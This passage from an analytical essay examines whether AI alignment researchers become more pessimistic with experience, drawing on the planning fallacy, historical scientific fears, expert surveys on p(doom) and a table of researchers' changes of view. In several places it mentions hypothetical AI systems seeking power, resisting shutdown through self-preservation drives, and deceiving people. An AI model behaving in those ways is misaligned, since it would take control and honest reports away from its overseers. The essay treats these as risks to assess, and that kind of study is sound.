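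Rickover was also defending his own slow and costly program, but psychologists have found a similar gap among people with much less to defend. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honors theses. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 29.7 percent met their own best estimate. The students were also asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible. They said 48.6 days on average, and about half missed that estimate too.

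The students already knew that they often finished work late. In a classroom survey, similar students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. Buehler and colleagues then tested whether recalling past experience would make predictions more accurate. Before predicting when they would finish a one-hour computer exercise, some students described how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Their predictions hardly differed from those of students who had recalled nothing. The optimistic bias disappeared only among students who also had to write a plausible story in which they finished this exercise at their usual time. Even then, their predictions were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average compared with 1.8 for students with no prompting, because some of them were now too pessimistic.

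These results fit the first half of the life cycle much better than the second, since people were too optimistic about their own work but years of missed deadlines had not made them cynical, perhaps because they blamed each failure on a temporary cause. Other students who predicted when a participant would finish were too pessimistic, by 1.7 days, and were no more accurate than the participants. In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, which cites this research, Yudkowsky writes that experienced outsiders are often both less optimistic and "much more accurate" than planners. The outsiders in this experiment were fellow undergraduates, so the result doesn't refute him, but it does show that less optimistic predictions aren't always more accurate.

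*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) compares inflation-adjusted cost overruns across about 11,700 large projects of 25 types. Every type cost more than planned on average, but by very different amounts.

| Project type | Number of projects | Mean cost overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
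| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

A forecaster who compares AI alignment to nuclear engineering will therefore expect something very different from one who compares it to software. Most IT projects stay within budget, and the high average in the IT row comes from a minority with very large overruns. Someone who expects a typical software project to stay within budget is right, but would badly underestimate the total cost of a hundred projects by assuming they all will.

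Success also gets rarer as the number of requirements grows. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), the Oxford researcher Alexander Budzier reports that half of the projects he studied came in on budget. Only 8 percent were both on budget and on time, and about 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. This pattern is discouraging if safe AI requires many things to go right together, as Yudkowsky believes.

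Optimism doesn't explain all of these overruns, though. Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters sometimes understate costs on purpose to get a project approved. Most of the projects still produced a road, a power station or a working computer system, a better outcome than Yudkowsky expects for alignment.

### Two ways for AI to be harder than expected

When a reactor is harder to build than expected, it runs late or doesn't work. With AI, the effect on risk depends on which problem researchers underestimated. If making AI *capable* is harder than it looks, dangerous systems arrive later and the near-term risk falls, but if the harder problem is making capable AI *safe*, the risk rises.

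Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer gives powerful AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within twenty years and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her p(doom) for the period is 10 percent. After ten years of work, she learns that building powerful AI and making it safe are both harder than she thought, so she halves the first figure to 25 percent and doubles the second to 40 percent. Her p(doom) is still 10 percent, even though she has gone through the whole life cycle.

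Dartmouth and the failed predictions that followed are evidence that researchers underestimated how hard it would be to build capable AI. Someone in 1956 who made the same mistake and feared that thinking machines would take over by 1976 would have worried too early. The life-cycle account holds only if people underestimate the difficulty of safety more than they underestimate the difficulty of capability. Recently capability has sometimes come sooner than expected, as with the Mathematical Olympiad result that Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought unlikely. Such surprises bring the danger nearer, but they don't show that a problem was harder than it looked.

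### Fears that experience reduced

Molecular biologists in the 1970s were afraid of their new experiments at first and became less afraid with experience. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the work. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to halt certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976, began to loosen them in 1978, and had exempted most experiments from them by the early 1980s.

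By the time the rules were loosened, researchers had learned that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and experts who reviewed the evidence doubted that anyone could turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. In one test, scientists put the genes of a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. No one traced an outbreak to the research. James Watson came to publicly regret signing the 1974 letter. Biologists also lobbied for looser rules because they wanted to get on with their work, so the loosening doesn't only reflect what they had learned.

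The early worry still looks reasonable. In 1974 nobody had the data, the harm could have been large, and waiting set some laboratories back a year or two. The signatories did not claim disaster was likely, so later good news does not prove they misjudged the odds. They became less afraid because they could test the hazard on a small scale and survive a bad result. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers will not have that chance with the failures that matter most.

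In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off fusion between nitrogen nuclei in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. The Manhattan Project physicists could not test this on a small scale. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't happen, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first explosion. Fusion spreads only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot region loses it by radiation. They calculated that the losses would always be larger, even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The margin fell to a factor of about 1.6 only at temperatures far beyond anything the bombs of the time could produce, but they still recommended further work.

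Checking this fear was clearly worthwhile, since it took a few physicists a short time and everything was at stake. They reduced the fear with a calculation based on physics they already understood fairly well. AI researchers have no comparable equation for weighing the forces that push a system toward takeover against those that hold it back, so they can't settle their own worry the same way.

Any list of such cases also has a selection effect. If the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody would have survived to record that Teller was right, so a history of fears about the end of the world can contain only false alarms, however well founded some of the fears were. Histories of lesser dangers include both false alarms and dangers that people underestimated. For example, many early users of X-rays and radium handled them carelessly and learned about the danger from burns and cancers.

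Nuclear physicists also made a serious error in the other direction, by underestimating how well a bomb would work. The designers of the hydrogen bomb used in the 1954 Castle Bravo test assumed that one form of lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing. The lithium did react, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. The extra force made the test more dangerous, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

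### The rocket comparison and Pope's reply

Yudkowsky told Patel that in the previous twenty years he had rarely learned that alignment was easier than he thought. He argued that surprises will mostly be bad, just as a mistake rarely makes a rocket fly better, a comparison he had already used on the podcast Bankless in early 2023.

This is good reasoning about an engineer's own design. The engineer chooses the fuel load, engine and flight path because they work well together according to the calculations, so if the calculations are wrong, the combination will probably do worse than planned.

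Quintin Pope (2023), an alignment researcher who put his own estimate of doom at around 5 percent, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that Yudkowsky is like an outside commentator listing reasons why a rocket will fail, not the engineer building it. A mistake by the engineer makes the rocket less likely to fly, but a mistake by the commentator makes it more likely to. Pope allows that Yudkowsky's remark on Bankless could instead refer to an alignment optimist with a faulty model. He accepts the logic of that reading, but not the choice of rockets as the analogy.

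Pope is right about the direction of the adjustment, but it may be small. Suppose someone would give humanity a 5 percent chance of surviving powerful AI before hearing Yudkowsky's specific arguments, and 1 percent after. If half the arguments turn out to be wrong, the estimate should rise, but not much above 5 percent. So the real disagreement is over the starting estimate. Yudkowsky thinks safe AI is a small target that developers will miss unless they know exactly what they are doing, and Pope disagrees.

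Pope also thinks rocketry is a poor guide to machine learning. A rocket will explode if someone doubles its fuel tanks at random, but a developer can double the size of a neural network or its training data and usually get a system that works, often a better one. Researchers can also swap neighboring layers of some networks with little loss, or join parts of separately trained networks. Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where intuitions from everyday objects mislead people.

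His examples show that neural networks keep performing well under rough treatment, but the dispute is about what a capable network will aim at. If networks can easily be made to perform well without also gaining good aims, forgiving methods make AI more dangerous, much as the extra lithium reaction did with the bomb. Pope expects good aims to come with good performance, because existing alignment techniques have mostly worked with new training methods so far.

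Pope also responds to the remark that optimists are waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics". He calls the suggestion that he is hopeful only because he is inexperienced "pretty patronizing", but concedes that this doesn't make it false. His reply is that cynics have a poor record, not that optimists have already met the real difficulties of alignment. Classical learning theory led experts to expect that a network with far more adjustable numbers than it needed would memorize its training examples and fail on new ones. They had detailed explanations of why deep learning would not work, but it did. Pope counts Yudkowsky among the doubters, quoting an old passage in which Yudkowsky ridiculed the hope that a big enough network would start to think because it resembled a brain. In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky had also assumed that generative adversarial networks,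 a way of training AI to produce images, could not have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says that they worked within a day.

This is good evidence against trusting a veteran's pessimism just because he is a veteran. It is weaker evidence that new ideas usually succeed, because Pope chose deep learning as his example already knowing that it had worked. Earlier in the essay, he lists eleven inventive ways researchers have tried to improve on standard training and says most of them "don't work very well". So most clever ideas disappoint even in his own field, though a few did far better than skeptics expected, and the whole industry now depends on them.

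### Which past cases resemble alignment?

Pope and Yudkowsky both treat AI as a historical exception. Pope says machine learning is its own kind of thing, and Yudkowsky thinks AI differs from other technologies because nobody will survive the first major failure. People who study projects have learned to distrust such claims. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), managers who see their projects as unique do significantly worse than others, and Budzier calls the word "unique" the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout. But some things are unusual, and in his essay on planning Yudkowsky recommends comparing a new project with past ones only when they are broadly similar.

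Alignment research is probably similar enough to other hard technical problems that its schedules will slip and its first attempts will fail. If a researcher says that a new method will solve the problem within three years, it will probably take longer, and the first version will probably fail. This is a good reason to discount a low risk estimate that depends on one particular plan working on time. It matters less for an estimate that depends on developers noticing failures and correcting them, since Rickover's engineers did that.

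There is no comparable database of early estimates of danger. Biologists and bomb physicists became less afraid as they learned more, while X-ray workers became more afraid. Historians remember these episodes because they were dramatic, so they may not be representative. We can't tell from them whether researchers new to a dangerous technology usually underestimate or overestimate the danger.

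## Do researchers who know the arguments better give higher estimates?

Surveys can compare researchers who know AI alignment well with researchers who don't. Seth Herd, an academic who turned to alignment full-time, predicted the result in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum: "The more people think seriously about this question, the more pessimistic they are." He thought people's estimates level off at different points, but that nearly all end up far above 10 percent. He also argued that their opinion should count for more than that of superforecasters, generalists with top records on short-range questions, who give much lower estimates. He reasoned that time spent on a task is the most important factor in succeeding at it.

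Another forum member asked for a citation and doubted that the pattern held even within AI safety, where many organizations seemed to work on practical problems without giving much credence to extinction. People who read the arguments and reject them also have little reason to say so publicly, so it is hard to know how many there are. Herd replied that he had no clean citation and didn't think one existed. He was relying on the many individual opinions and surveys he had read, and on his impression that people with low estimates rarely engage with the strongest arguments for high ones. He said he would be shocked, but very happy, if the correlation turned out not to exist.

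Herd's point about time is strongest for tasks where people find out how well they did, and forecasters of human extinction can't find that out. But his claim about the correlation is separate from his claim about who deserves trust, and a few surveys provide some evidence about the correlation.

### Knowing the vocabulary

The most direct test so far is a small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed invitations to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most invitations went to researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 100 went to doctoral students in machine learning. Field also invited AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project, and they make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

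Respondents rated their own familiarity with eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from machine learning: machine learning algorithms, logistic regression, empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields. The other four came from AI safety:

- the alignment problem itself
- *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people
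- *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on
- *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58 percent for scalable oversight, 63 percent for instrumental convergence and 77 percent for coherent extrapolated volition. (Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at only 21 percent, but that is the share who claimed to know it at least a fair amount.)

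Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree with it less. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. This is weak, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Of two respondents picked at random, the one who knew the term better would be the more worried roughly 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. Because the sample is small, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but these figures don't support that.

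Another comparison looks more striking but rests on few people. About 25 respondents said they knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and only 15 percent of them (about four people) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

The differences between professions are much larger. The table shows respondents' average agreement before they read anything, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field told them that AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

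| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
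| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were 9 percent of the sample. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so the group probably had seven people. If one of the seven had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated instead of strongly disagreeing, the group's average would have been 2.14 instead of 1.57. The industry averages seem to come from 14 people.

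Those seven may also account for most of the overall correlation. If they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence a little above "know a fair amount", and everyone else averaged about "heard of it", they would produce a correlation of roughly −0.18 even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's opinion. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that ordinary machine learning researchers who know more about alignment are more worried about it.

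The choice of concepts adds to the problem because people who were already worried about AI coined or popularized several of the terms, and a researcher would mostly meet them by reading those people's work. A researcher who had never heard of coherent extrapolated volition might still have thought hard about whether a trained system will pursue the aims its developers intended, but the survey would record them as unfamiliar with the subject. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and nobody checked whether they could explain the terms.

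Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. The table partly supports this. Safety researchers were much less confident that people can always switch an AI off, and knowing why an AI might resist shutdown is a reason to doubt it. But the groups differed least on the statement closest to instrumental convergence, that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs. Slightly more than half of all respondents agreed with it, though most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Many researchers seem to have reached this premise on their own and still were not as concerned as the safety researchers.

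The groups differed more over how close AGI is. Safety researchers were far more likely to think existing methods could produce it, and far less likely to think it too distant to worry about. Part of the apparent gap in alignment knowledge is therefore a disagreement about capabilities. The researchers' answers about capabilities may have changed as AI has advanced.

Field also describes two worldviews. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will lack goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected future systems to have a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. The evidence for these worldviews is that the answers correlate, but they would also correlate if respondents were spread evenly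 along a single scale from relaxed to worried, so this doesn't show that experts divide into two camps. Field drew a link between two answers only when their correlation was at least 0.25. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated would have fallen just short.

The respondents who were most worried about catastrophe knew slightly less about the machine learning concepts. If experience means experience of building AI, the survey is weak evidence against Herd's claim.

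### Having thought about the subject

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI avoids the vocabulary problem and is far larger. Its respondents said how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts, "very little" meant that they couldn't remember thinking about it, "a little" that it had come up in conversation a few times, "a lot" that they had thought enough to have views of their own, and "a great deal" that it had been a particular interest.

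People in the top two categories gave a median of 9 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and people in the bottom two gave 5 percent. The difference is in the direction Herd predicted, but smaller. The middle half of all answers covered about 19 percentage points, so a 4-point gap between the medians leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Both medians are below 10 percent, and Herd expected nearly everyone to end up well above that. His defenders could fairly reply that having views of one's own is a low standard, and that few of these respondents had spent years on alignment.

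Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference on the question about the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence. They say that 71 percent of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of people who had thought little. But the same appendix gives a median of 5 percent for the people who had thought more. If that median is right, at least half of that group gave 5 percent or less, so 71 percent of them can't have given more than 10 percent. The 71 percent figure also fits badly with the whole sample, where only 38 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10 percent or more. Someone probably made an error compiling the comparison, and the medians of 5 and 9 percent are a safer guide.

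Researchers with more years in their current field were less likely to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among all respondents, 58 percent did so, compared with 54 percent of those with five or more years in their field, 51 percent of those with ten or more, and 48 percent of those with twenty or more. The decline is small and could reflect differences between generations. It doesn't refute the life-cycle account, which concerns experience of alignment rather than of AI in general.

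### Specialists and interested outsiders

Few recent surveys have used the same questions for safety specialists and other AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a study in which thousands of researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words, and existential risk was not among the top ten. The article presents this as a corrective to media hype. But someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still write about misinformation or unemployment, which seem much more likely and are easier to address. The study shows which concerns researchers raise, but it provides little evidence on whether those who know the arguments better give higher estimates.

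A poll from February 2026 gives a rough idea of what specialists think. Before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 percent and their mean 34 percent. The AI researchers whom the 2023 survey asked about the next hundred years had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14 percent. This fivefold difference in medians is much larger than the difference between researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought little.

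The comparison is loose because more than two years separate the two polls, the attendees were invited, and many of them work on policy or other risks instead of alignment. Even so, the results don't fully match Herd's description. A quarter of the attendees gave 14 percent or less, which is not far above 10, and the lowest answer was 5 percent.

The life-cycle account also predicts that specialists' estimates will be closer together than AI researchers'. The specialists' answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 22 for the AI researchers, so by that measure they disagree about as much. Percentage points may exaggerate the specialists' relative disagreement, because a group whose answers are mostly near zero has little room to spread out. In terms of odds, moving from 1 percent to 2 is about as large a step as moving from 33 percent to 50,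 and on that scale the specialists are probably closer to one another than the AI researchers are. But with answers as far apart as 5 and 95 percent, the specialists have not converged on Yudkowsky's view or any other.

People who probably have much less experience also give high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the event, more than three times the AI researchers' mean on a similar question. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to come. The Harvard question also had an extra qualification, respondents picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

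The Harvard audience had a higher mean estimate than the specialists, who had a higher mean than AI researchers in general. This is not the order the life-cycle account would suggest. People can arrive at 50 percent without having struggled with an alignment problem. Interest in the danger seems to predict a high estimate at least as well as knowledge of it does, although the differences between the polls make this ranking tentative.

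### Does exposure to the arguments change minds?

An experiment can avoid the question of who chose to learn about AI risk, because the researcher decides who learns what. Field included a small one. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements again afterwards:

- an essay in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, sets out the alignment problem
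- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that concentrates on other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of where AI may be heading in the near future
- for comparison, a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention AGI or existential risk

Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, though it didn't change their opinions measurably more than the others did. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews and may be defensive about them.

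The experiment may also have been too small to detect anything but a large shift, since only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. Reading for five minutes is also a poor substitute for working on a problem for years. On the life-cycle account, researchers become pessimistic through their own failures, so the account could be true even if no essay ever changed a researcher's mind. But the result does count against a simpler idea that often goes with it, that skeptics would change their minds if someone showed them the arguments.

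Vael Gates gave researchers more time with the arguments. In early 2022 Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented the standard case for existential risk and asked what they thought of it. (Field later used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned them into the nine statements.) When Gates's team followed up some months later, about half of the interviewees said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

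That is a larger effect than Field's passages had, perhaps because an interviewer, unlike an essay, can answer objections. But some people who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs may have come to see the question as more serious or more complicated without becoming more worried. Participants were also reporting to the team that had interviewed them, so some may have been reluctant to say the conversation had changed nothing. There was no comparison group that had talked about something else. According to Field, Gates also found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. If so, some researchers who dismissed the arguments may have been reacting partly to how the arguments were written.

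### Language models that think for longer

With language models, a researcher can make the same respondent think more or less about AI risk and compare the answers. Many models can write out their reasoning before they reply, and the user can often set how much they reason. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models the general extinction question, five times at every reasoning setting each model offers. Each model gave a probability and a range that it was 90 percent confident contained the right figure.

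The models' median probability was 10 percent, and more reasoning barely changed their best guesses. It did raise the upper bound of their range. Compared with a medium amount of reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher with the maximum.

Across different models, the more expensive ones, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7 percent for the cheapest to about 13 percent for the most expensive. But the same model's estimate hardly changes when it thinks for longer, so the gap between models must come from something other than better thinking about AI risk, such as what their developers trained them on. A survey comparing alignment researchers with other people can mislead in the same way, because the two groups may have differed before either had learned anything about alignment.

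Language models are a poor stand-in for researchers in most other respects. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgments and probably echo their training data, including published expert polls. In 18 percent of the explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A model that reasons for longer only goes over the information it already has. It runs no experiments and meets no new difficulties, so the study can't show how years of alignment work would affect a person's estimate.

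### Where the difference lies

The correlation Herd described probably exists, but its size depends on who is being compared. Among AI researchers in general, those who have thought more about the subject give a median estimate 4 points higher, and those who know the vocabulary are slightly more concerned. Specialists in existential risk give estimates about 20 points higher than everyone else.

Most of the difference in estimates is between people who work on AI risk and people who don't. Among ordinary researchers, whose knowledge of alignment varies a great deal, estimates don't clearly rise with knowledge, which they should if learning about alignment steadily made people more pessimistic. Worried people may be more likely to take jobs in AI risk, but the pattern would also fit a version of the life-cycle account in which people discover the real difficulties only by working on the problem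 full-time, and learn little about them from reading or thinking.

Grace and colleagues note that their result may reflect selection, since people may think a lot about the social impacts of AI because they are already concerned. A third factor, such as expecting powerful AI within ten years, could also give someone reason both to study alignment and to give a high estimate, even if nothing they learn about alignment changes that estimate.

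Herd had already accepted that people who find AGI intuitively dangerous are more likely to enter the field, and then tend to notice evidence that confirms their fears. But he argued that if they were wrong, a substantial number should have changed their minds after hearing every argument for optimism. That's a reasonable test, but surveying people who work on AI risk today isn't enough to carry it out, because those who became less worried may have moved on to other work. Someone would have to record researchers' estimates when they start and ask them again years later, including the ones who left.

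## Have individual researchers grown more pessimistic over time?

Several well-known researchers have become much more worried about AI, but most of those who explain the change give a reason other than the difficulty of alignment. Their statements are *longitudinal evidence*, which follows the same people over time and so tests the life-cycle account more directly than comparing novices with veterans. The evidence is patchy, because no published study seems to have tracked alignment researchers' risk estimates from the start of their careers. It consists of public statements by famous people, surveys in which different people answered similar questions in different years, and two panels in which the same people answered questions about AI progress twice.

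### Researchers who changed their minds

The table lists eleven changes of view by eight people. Several figures come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which usually gives one statement per person, though Dan Hendrycks mentions an earlier estimate in his. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on whether AI will seek power, raised his estimate from 5 percent to above 10, according to *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, an online summary of the arguments. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano's latest statement.

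| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Reason the person gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | About 2000: a smart enough mind will automatically be nice | Early 2000s: only if its designers make it so | A flaw in his own argument |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2000s: alignment is hard, but his institute might solve it | 2022: humanity will almost certainly fail | His institute and others tried and did not solve it |
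| Paul Christiano | 2019: even odds that humanity rises to a challenge like this | 2022: lower odds | The response to COVID |
| Paul Christiano | 2023: 20% for mass death and 46% for a ruined future, within 10 years of powerful AI | September 2026: "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" | None quoted |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2021: 5% by 2070 | 2022: above 10% | None in his short update |
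| Dan Hendrycks | 2021: about 20% | 2023: above 80% | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Before 2023: AI smarter than people is at least 30 to 50 years away | 2023: 5 to 20 years away, and a threat to humanity | AI improved faster than he expected |
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2023: the danger is too distant to worry about | 2023: about 20% | ChatGPT was far ahead of what he expected |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023: about 20%, with no idea how to fix the problem | January 2026: more hopeful "by a big margin" | His research on a safer kind of AI |
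| Jan Leike | 2023: between 10% and 90% | January 2026: alignment is unsolved but looks increasingly solvable | Newer models misbehave less in tests |
| Alex Turner | 2021: theorems suggest that capable agents tend to seek power | 2024: several standard arguments for catastrophe are wrong | Flaws in the arguments |

Yudkowsky appears twice because he changed his mind for two different reasons. Around 2000 he wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible. He reasoned that if there are facts about right and wrong, a mind far smarter than ours would discover and act on them. Within a few years he found a gap in this argument, which is that a mind can know what people consider right without caring about it. No failed experiment prompted the change.

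His second change fits the life-cycle account well. In April 2022, two months before he published the passage about young scientists, he wrote that his institute had not solved alignment and that he didn't expect anyone else to solve it in time. He had worked on the problem for about twenty years and had grown more pessimistic because the work failed. But he also proposed the account, probably with his own career in mind, so his case isn't an independent test of it.

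Hinton and Bengio had each worked on neural networks for decades before they became worried. Hinton was struck that language models, with far fewer connections than a human brain, knew far more than any one person, and that many copies of a model could pool what each had learned. Bengio had assumed that human-level AI was decades or even centuries off until ChatGPT changed his mind. This reverses the order in the life-cycle account, since both men became worried first, and Bengio took up safety research because he was worried.

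Hinton's published figures since then don't show that he became less worried. He put the risk at more than 50 percent in 2024 and at 10 to 20 percent in 2026, but in the same 2024 talk he explained that 50 percent was his own impression, and that he preferred to say 10 to 20 because that range took account of what other people he knew believed. In August 2025 he offered a hopeful idea, that developers might give AI something like a mother's concern for her child. That December, when CNN asked whether his worry had grown, he said it probably had, because AI had advanced even faster than he expected, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. Deception has more to do with alignment than with speed, so he may now be worried about both.

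In 2019, Christiano and Rohin Shah both told interviewers that they might change their views if they learned more about how institutions handle AI safety problems. Christiano later did change his mind, because the pandemic gave him some evidence about how institutions handle problems in general. Anyone could have learned the same thing from the news without doing alignment research.

His 2026 statement may reflect a different kind of change. His 2023 figures covered the ten years *after* somebody builds powerful AI. If he has since come to expect powerful AI soon, the same figures imply a serious near-term risk, and he could have made the new statement without learning anything new about alignment.

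Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of catastrophe had the largest recorded change, rising from 20% to more than 80% in two years, at least a sixteenfold increase in the odds. Carlsmith's odds roughly doubled. Neither stated a reason, so their changes support the claim that estimates rise with time, but not that technical difficulties cause the rise.

### Researchers who became more hopeful

Working on the problem made Bengio more hopeful. He told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had grown over the previous year, though three years earlier he had been close to despair. He had founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. He hopes it could also check other AI systems' actions and block dangerous ones.

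The life-cycle account can plausibly explain Bengio's optimism. He has a promising method that nobody has yet tried at full scale, which puts him at the hopeful start of the cycle. He may grow gloomier as his team builds the system, which anyone can check in a few years. The account explains Leike's optimism less well, because he had already led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic for years and was citing results from finished models. His change was modest, though, since he did not claim that alignment was solved and had been fairly optimistic about his approach as early as 2022. Both men also have something at stake, since Bengio runs the organization developing his method and Leike works for a company that sells the models he was praising.

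Turner has rejected some of the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe, including ones he helped to build. He and his colleagues proved that, for most goals, an ideal agent will tend to keep its options open, for instance by not letting itself be switched off. People worried about AI often cited the result. Turner later argued that little can be inferred from it about trained systems, which need not resemble ideal agents. Yet in October 2026 he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, a higher estimate than most of the field gives.

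Evan Hubinger is missing from the table because one dated estimate can't show a change. His September 2026 estimate was more than 10 percent within the next decade. It became widely known because he gave it in support of a former colleague's viral warning, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he also said there is no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI. In a November 2025 essay, he had already called alignment a hard, unsolved problem, though he judged most existing models fairly well aligned. His worry rests on the difficulty of alignment, as the account predicts, but he may have been just as worried for the same reason ten years ago.

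### How many cases fit

Someone might become more worried because alignment proved harder than expected, AI's capabilities came faster, institutions behaved worse, or an argument for optimism turned out to be wrong. The table below sorts the eleven changes by these four reasons, with changes toward optimism counted under the matching reason.

| Reason given | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|
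| Alignment looks harder, or easier, than expected | 1 | 2 |
| Capabilities came faster | 2 | 0 |
| Institutions behaved worse | 1 | 0 |
| An argument turned out to be wrong | 1 | 1 |
| None quoted | 3 | 0 |

Only Yudkowsky's 2022 change fits the life-cycle account as he states it. Two researchers became less pessimistic because alignment had started to look more manageable. If all three unexplained cases turned out to be about alignment, the count would be four to two in the account's favor, which would still not be decisive.

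Sorting the cases this way requires some judgment, because people often have several reasons and mention the one that suits the occasion. Faster progress can also make alignment harder in practice by leaving less time to work on it, and Yudkowsky's despair in 2022 was partly about time.

The public figures in the table are also not a representative sample, and people rarely announce small decreases in their estimates, such as from 5 percent to 3. Yudkowsky's institute collected several of these statements to show that experts are worried. The table also leaves out researchers who did not change their minds. Shah, for example, said in 2019 that there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would be safe even without extra effort from people worried about catastrophe. In December 2025, after six more years of safety research, he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely.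 The table alone could therefore give the impression that nearly everyone has changed their estimate, and that most have become more pessimistic.

### AI researchers from 2016 to 2023

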